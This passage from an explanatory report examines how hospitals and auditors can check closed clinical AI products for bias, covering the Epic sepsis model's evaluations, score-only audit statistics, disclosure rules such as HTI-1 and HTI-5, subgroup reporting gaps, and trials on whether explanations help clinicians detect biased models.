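The original version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site. This time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were close to what outsiders found. The third column repeats the check that exposed the original, which again required nothing from the model but its scores. It counts only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or lactate (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis). The AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the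 new version can't owe much of its performance to clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

A hospital can't rely on another's results because hospitals set the alarm at different scores, as the fourth column shows. A score of 20 would set off the alarm in Michigan but not at the other three. The results also exclude patients who already had sepsis by the end of the first hour, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if there is no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and counting them as missed would lower the share detected there from 60% to about 42%.

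The AUC also depends on what counts as one prediction. The figures in the table treat each hospital visit as a single case. When the researchers treated each score as a separate case and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many evaluations work at the patient level, so it is worth checking which level was used before comparing a maker's AUC with anyone else's.

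Wong and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group, but they saw no other major differences. This comparison could miss a bias, because patients were labeled as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians overlook sepsis more often in one group, the patients they miss are labeled as not having it, and the model is scored as correct when it misses them too.

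All four sites had tuned the model first, so the study didn't measure how it performs without tuning. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### Two statistics that need only scores

A hospital can go beyond counting errors if it knows its patients' ages and diagnoses. Sharma, whose matched erasure test requires a model's activations, also proposes two statistics for auditors who have only scores. One is the correlation between score and age among patients without the disease:

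ρ = Spearman correlation of score and age, healthy patients only

Spearman's correlation compares ranks. It is 1 when the oldest patient has the highest score, the second oldest the second highest and so on, and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Suppose a glaucoma product gives five healthy people these scores:

| Age | Score | Rank by age | Rank by score | Difference in rank, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
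| 40 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 70 | 0.40 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 80 | 0.30 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n patients and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

The scores follow age closely, although none of these people has glaucoma. (A real audit needs hundreds of patients, since five could line up like this by chance.)

The other statistic is the fall in AUC after matching:

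D = AUC on all patients − AUC on matched patients

The auditor matches patients on age and sex, as in the erasure test, then recalculates the AUC within the matched set. A worthless product that used the patient's age as its score might have an AUC of 0.75 at a clinic where the ill are older. After matching, its AUC would drop to about 0.5, so D would be 0.25. If the score were unrelated to age or sex, D would be close to zero.

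Sharma calculated both statistics for classifiers built on the same foundation models as in the erasure experiments. On PAPILA, the glaucoma dataset whose healthy volunteers are younger than its patients, ρ ranged from 0.26 to 0.30. It was 0.07 to 0.11 on ODIR-5K, where age and glaucoma are only weakly related, and 0.16 to 0.27 on chest X-rays. For RETFound, the eye model, matching on age lowered the AUC by 0.042 on PAPILA and 0.012 on ODIR-5K. Both statistics were therefore larger on PAPILA than on ODIR-5K, and the erasure test had also found the strongest dependence on age on PAPILA.

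An ophthalmologist's review of PAPILA photographs of healthy eyes illustrates such a correlation. The ten eyes with the highest glaucoma scores belonged to people 15 years older than those with the lowest, but the hollow in the optic disc, which widens in glaucoma, was about the same size in both groups. The review involved only one reader and 20 eyes, but any hospital could repeat it on a closed product with its own photographs.

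Neither statistic identifies the source of the dependence. A model that uses age correctly, like the one at the imaginary glaucoma clinic, will give healthy older people higher scores, and so will one that mistakes the normal signs of ageing for glaucoma. Some of the older "healthy" people may also have early disease that nobody has diagnosed. Sharma argues that a real link between age and disease can't explain a correlation among people who don't have the disease, but that holds only for a model that is supposed to judge just the signs in the eye. A high ρ is therefore a good reason to question the maker, but it doesn't show bias by itself.

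The statistics can also help detect changes in a model. Fine-tuning RETFound on PAPILA raised D from 0.042 to about 0.10 but hardly changed the AUC. A hospital that tunes a product on its own patients, as all four sites did with the sepsis model, could calculate both numbers before and after tuning.

### Substitute models

An auditor who can submit thousands of records or images to the product might try to build a copy by training a new model to reproduce the product's scores. The auditor can then inspect the copy with gradients, probes or any other method. LIME does this on a small scale, fitting a simple model to the product's scores for variations on a single patient's case.

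Two models can give the same answers but reach them differently. In the SHAP example, the three formulas for race and neighbourhood agreed on every patient's prediction but differed in how much they attributed to race. If the product used one formula and the substitute another, they would agree on every real patient, but the explanation of the substitute would still be wrong about the product. A tester could tell them apart only with an artificial record, such as one that puts a Black patient in a different neighbourhood.

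A substitute model can also agree with the product on most patients and still miss the bias an auditor is looking for. Suppose a product detects collapsed lungs and relies on the chest drain in 30 of 1,000 patients. A substitute that never learned about drains could disagree with the product on all 30 and still match it 97% of the time.

Rebuilding a model from a published description of how it was trained has similar limits. DeGrave and colleagues built a smaller version of the competition winner using the same training data and procedure, so they expected it to behave like the original. However, they did not present their results as conclusions about the original.

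A substitute model is therefore best used to identify possible biases, which the auditor must then confirm on the real product. If the substitute's heat maps highlight the drain, the auditor can submit X-rays with the drain covered to the real product and check whether its output changes.

### Makers who decline

DeGrave and colleagues wanted to audit more skin cancer models, but the developers of several, including high-profile ones, declined to share the weights the team needed to train its generators. The team also could not obtain the version of ModelDerm that received European approval. Its findings therefore cover only the models it could obtain, and nobody outside the other companies can say whether the remaining products have the same faults. A patient who uses the approved version of ModelDerm learns little from an audit of its predecessor.

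### What makers have to disclose

If a maker won't open its model, the next best source of information is what the law requires the maker to publish. As of December 2026 that is not much, and the United States is about to require less.

The FDA clears AI products that count as medical devices, but its guidance to makers is not binding. Alu and colleagues summarise principles the FDA has published with other regulators, under which makers should explain a device's intended use, how it reaches its results and its known limitations, including groups that were under-represented in the data. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA also recommends reporting performance for subgroups such as age, sex and race.

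The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies software that hospitals use for patient records, and hospitals rely on this certification to take part in certain Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a binding rule has required certified software that offers a predictive tool to give users 31 facts about the tool, often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says they include who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the maker must state in plain language whether the tool uses particular demographic data or social circumstances. According to Alu and colleagues, the rule also covers the tool's inputs and measures of its fairness.

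If such a card had listed antibiotics among the inputs, a hospital would have had reason to suspect that the original sepsis model depended on antibiotic orders, though the card would not have proved it. Researchers instead had to work towards that suspicion from the model's scores.

In late 2025, the ONC proposed to abolish the model card requirement, less than a year after it began. *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, an analysis by the law firm Reed Smith, gives two reasons the agency offered: nobody had demonstrated that the cards were clinically useful, and removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule came on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) describes it as much more modest than the proposal, and it removes 14 certification criteria instead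 of 34. It still abolishes the model card requirement, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports. It also removes the duty to manage the risks of these tools.

Under ONC's rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), most of the changes take effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027. After that, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it in their contracts.

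The European Union's AI Act will require more, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Makers will then have to examine their training data for bias and tell users, where appropriate, how well a system performs for specific groups. Authorities will be able to see the training data and, if other checks prove insufficient, the source code.

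### Results for separate groups

Published studies could help a hospital or regulator check a closed model for bias, but most report too little about how the model performs for different groups of patients. In *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology*, Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) found 545 studies that had tested commercial radiology products on patients, covering 252 products. Of these studies, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 of the 545 (14%) gave both the size of the groups and the product's results for them, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity.

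Reporting of results by group has not clearly improved. The odds that a study included them rose by an estimated 4% per year of publication, but that estimate is compatible with no change. Studies sponsored by a product's maker were no more or less likely to include them. One person carried out the review's search, which ended in November 2024, so the review may have missed some studies.

Walston and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much an overall result can hide. If S is the overall sensitivity (the share of ill patients the product detects) and x is a group's share of the patients, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

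S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

One widely tested chest X-ray product detected an average of 84% of ill patients, and 47% of the patients in its studies were women. At that rate, the product would miss 160 of every 1,000 ill patients. If all 160 were among the 470 women, it would still detect 310 of them, or 66%. Asian patients typically made up 14% of these datasets, which would be 140 of the 1,000 ill patients. The product could miss all 140 and still detect 84% of ill patients overall.

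These are the worst possible cases, not estimates. Strictly, x should be the group's share of ill patients, which may differ from its share of all patients. But the calculation shows that we can infer almost nothing about a small group from a good overall figure.

Combining existing studies would not always help either. The researchers estimated that a tuberculosis study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex to measure sensitivity in men and women separately, if 10% of patients have the disease and the product should detect 90% of them. One study with that rate of disease had 1,232 patients in total. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis datasets were probably too small.

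Official documents are no more informative, at least in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that the documents gave no results by age, sex or ethnicity for any approved product in its sample. They gave results by scanner brand for three products. One of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one manufacturer's machines and 69% on another's.

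Walston and colleagues point out that FDA clearance or a European CE mark indicates that a product performs its intended task, not that it is safe and unbiased for each patient group. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* suggests that buyers should ask whether the patients in the maker's tests resemble their own and who was left out. For example, a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients, and almost all excluded children.

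### How much access should auditors have?

The sepsis model is a good argument for deeper access. Hospitals had used it for about three years before a large outside test appeared, and researchers took nearly three more to publish evidence of a likely cause. Throughout that time, Epic could have printed the model's list of weights, which contained the answer. Alu and colleagues argue that outside audits take a lot of work and can still miss the cause of a problem. They propose that makers build in a running record of each model's data, versions, decisions and error rates by group, although they have tried this only on simulated patients.

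Makers have reasons to refuse access to a model. Its weights are easy to copy and may have cost a great deal to produce, so a single leak could hand the product to a competitor. Detailed knowledge of a model can also help people manipulate it, for instance by entering whatever diagnosis raises a patient's priority. Access can also threaten the privacy of patients whose records were used in training, because a model can sometimes reveal details of those records. Hospitals often supply the data on condition that the maker doesn't pass them on.

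These objections are much stronger for weights and raw training data than for a list of inputs, the definition of the label or a table of errors by group. A competitor can't rebuild a model from its false-alarm rate among women, and such a table endangers privacy only if a group is so small that readers could recognise its members. These three items would have helped most with the sepsis model and with the cost-based risk score whose label disadvantaged Black patients.

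A maker can allow deeper checks without fully disclosing its model. Casper and colleagues, who consider queries alone insufficient, suggest using technical, physical and legal safeguards so that auditors can inspect a model without being able to copy it. The maker could also keep the weights and run the auditor's tests on its own computers, for example by erasing age from the activations and returning only the change in AUC. The auditor would then have to make sure that the maker had tested the version it sells. The auditor could do this by including a few hundred cases that a hospital has already put through the product and checking that the scores are the same.

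## Do explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

The investigators who found shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors and skin cancer classifiers compared many cases and had time to follow up each suspicion. A clinician using a finished product sees one patient, one prediction and perhaps one explanation, and often has only minutes to decide.

A bias is a pattern across patients, so a doctor treating one patient may not notice it. Suppose a model gives everyone aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia. An investigator with the records of 200 such patients, 80 of whom had pneumonia, would find 200 high scores and see that 120 of them were false alarms. A doctor treating one 84-year-old would see a high score for a disease that is common at that age, which would not look odd. An explanation could help if it showed the doctor that the score came from the patient's age rather than signs of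 disease in the lungs.

### A randomised test with biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey et al., 2023) tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

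Each clinician worked through nine cases. According to The Hospitalist, the first two came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps (226).

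Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so anyone who could interpret the maps could detect the shortcut.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
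|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by 11.3 points, far more than the standard model improved it. Adding heat maps recovered about 2.3 of those points, but this could be chance, since the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial is consistent with a moderate benefit from heat maps, but not with one large enough to undo the damage. Clinicians who saw the biased predictions with heat maps still did clearly worse than they had with no AI.

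Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. To recognise from a bright patch over the ribs that a model relies too much on age, a clinician has to connect the patch with bone density and bone density with age. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them very little evidence of a pattern. However, these were written cases, and a doctor treating a real patient could examine the patient again or order another test.

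### Trials in which explanations helped

Other trials have found that explanations make doctors more accurate. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles with the help of a model. Its explanations named a sign that dermatologists recognise, such as radial lines at the edge of the lesion, and marked where it was. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on moles, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well.

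But every dermatologist judged the 16 images first with predictions alone and then again with explanations, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the images twice. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), an earlier study of the same kind of explanation with 116 clinicians, found that the explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses but not their accuracy.

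Explanations also helped radiologists look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Those who received explanations reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the model's output. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, but the group with explanations correctly classified about 77% of the healthy cases, compared with about 68% for the other group. Explanations seem to have helped these radiologists overrule false alarms.

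The form of an explanation can matter as much as its presence. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments. A language model's step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2% compared with no AI and by 7.2% compared with a diagnosis without an explanation. A list comparing several possible diagnoses helped less than the step-by-step reasoning. Heat maps have a weaker record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and heat maps added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

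Explanations such as "radial lines at the edge" may have done better than coloured patches because a doctor can check them against the picture. They would not necessarily expose a bias, because the sign can be present even if the model relied on something else. An average improvement can also hide worse results among the patients for whom the model is wrong.

### Persuasive when right and when wrong

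Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, separated the two cases. They asked 623 people without medical training to distinguish melanomas from moles in 12 photographs, with help from a model that classified ten of them correctly. Each person saw one of four kinds of output: only the prediction and its confidence, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much the AI changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

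| Output | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Overall, the written explanation helped most, but only because the model was usually right. Suppose a biased model is right for 90% of one group of patients and 50% of another. If people reacted as they did in this study, a written explanation would raise accuracy by 10.0 points for the first group, compared with 6.3 for the bare prediction. For the second group, it would lower accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the bare prediction. The explanation would improve average accuracy but widen the gap between the groups.

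Most of the wrong explanations were plausible. In one case the model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, with an explanation based on the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Irregularity is a real warning sign, so the explanation looked sound.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease from a photograph. The model's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever the explanation. The researchers attribute this to expertise, and medical students given the same task did follow the model more. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears that they resisted the model's errors.

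Experience may not fully protect clinicians from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* found instead that more experienced clinicians followed the AI more often, but it had only ten participants.

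Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the physicians in the skin study did best with the prediction alone. The preprint supports this only weakly. The prediction alone raised their accuracy by 8.1 points more than the written explanation did, but chance could easily produce that difference. With written explanations, however, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, even when the model was wrong. This is useful because a doctor who is unsure of a wrong answer is more likely to ask a colleague.

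Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and others saw the model's first. The researchers called people deferential if they were right only on images the model got right. Among physicians who received written explanations, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the model's diagnosis first, although final accuracy did not differ between the two orders. These figures are from the preprint. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026.

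Time pressure may add to the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, links over-reliance to hurried decisions and to explanations that users found very reassuring. But it also cites a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

### Why experience may not correct the error

A doctor who misses a model's bias with one patient might still notice it after seeing the outcomes of 50. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether 223 physicians would learn this way, but without any explanations. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as hardly sensitive. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered,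 regardless of label, and the physician saw each result immediately.

The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

Physicians who followed the labels created evidence that seemed to confirm them. With 30 patients in each group, those treatment rates lead to about 19 recoveries among the "highly sensitive" and 14 among the others, only because more of the first group received the drug. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate in both groups.

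In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 for one group and 47.2 for the other, when the correct rating was 0. Vinas and colleagues caution that the physicians had no medical knowledge of the disease to rely on and may have had good reason to trust an official-looking system. They might have done better with a real disease, but real outcomes arrive weeks later and reflect everything else that happened to the patient, which makes a false pattern harder to detect.

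### The false-reassurance argument

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that explaining single predictions gives clinicians false hope. The doctor cannot tell whether a post-hoc explanation is faithful. Even a faithful heat map leaves the doctor to guess why the highlighted area mattered to the model, and the doctor will usually assume a sensible medical reason. The explanation can then increase trust without making the prediction more likely to be right. They concluded that developers should focus on validating models thoroughly, by testing them on varied patients and at other hospitals.

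Evan Hackstadt (2026), a student writing for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, restates this case and compares such validation to the phased trials of new drugs. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended a drug to a patient whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, although the drug is meant for cancer that has. Watson cited a study showing that the drug works, but the study didn't support giving it to this patient.

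Defenders reply that explanations are most useful before a model is used in patient care. Under the checklist by Brankovic and colleagues, developers compare the most influential inputs in correct and incorrect predictions, trace what causes the errors, and check whether inputs such as race or age have an unexpectedly large influence. Clinicians judge whether the explanations make medical sense, and regulators review the records. Hackstadt also accepts this use, but he would reserve explanations for audits of the whole model and never use them to justify a single prediction to a patient.

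The remaining dispute is about which inputs doctors should see. Brankovic and colleagues would show clinicians only relevant inputs that they can act on. A long hospital stay, for example, predicts that a patient will get worse, but staff cannot change it, so it could be left out. This would make the display tidier, but if a model relies on the ward or the scanner, the display would also hide that sign of bias.

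The Jabbour trial supports the critics' main claim, since clinicians who saw a revealing heat map were still misled. It gives less support to the idea that explanations make matters worse, because accuracy was slightly higher with heat maps than without them. The clearest evidence of false reassurance comes from people without medical training who read fluent text. There is almost no evidence from everyday practice. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in local clinics, and none had tested whether explanations changed a decision.

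None of these trials tests the defenders' reply, because the participants were not auditing a model. The reply is based on cases such as the COVID-19 audit, in which the researchers followed up the heat maps with other tests. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, the typical participant had heat maps without such tests and was undecided about models with a shortcut. Validation can also miss a bias, since the cost-based risk score would have passed a test against its own label.

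### Warnings instead of explanations

A doctor may need to know when to distrust a model more than why it gave an answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of warnings meant to reduce automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's output uncritically. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models with a red, amber or green light.

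Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial does not show which of the two warnings was responsible. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. This is plausible for a planted mistake but less so for a bias the models share, such as the racial gap in depression diagnoses that McCalla and colleagues found in all ten of their models. If three of those models had rated a fourth, they could well have given it a green light.

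A hospital that has audited its model could give doctors a more specific warning, such as a note beside the score that the model overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80. Doctors would then not have to infer the bias from an explanation that highlights the ribs, but the hospital could only warn them about biases that had already been found.
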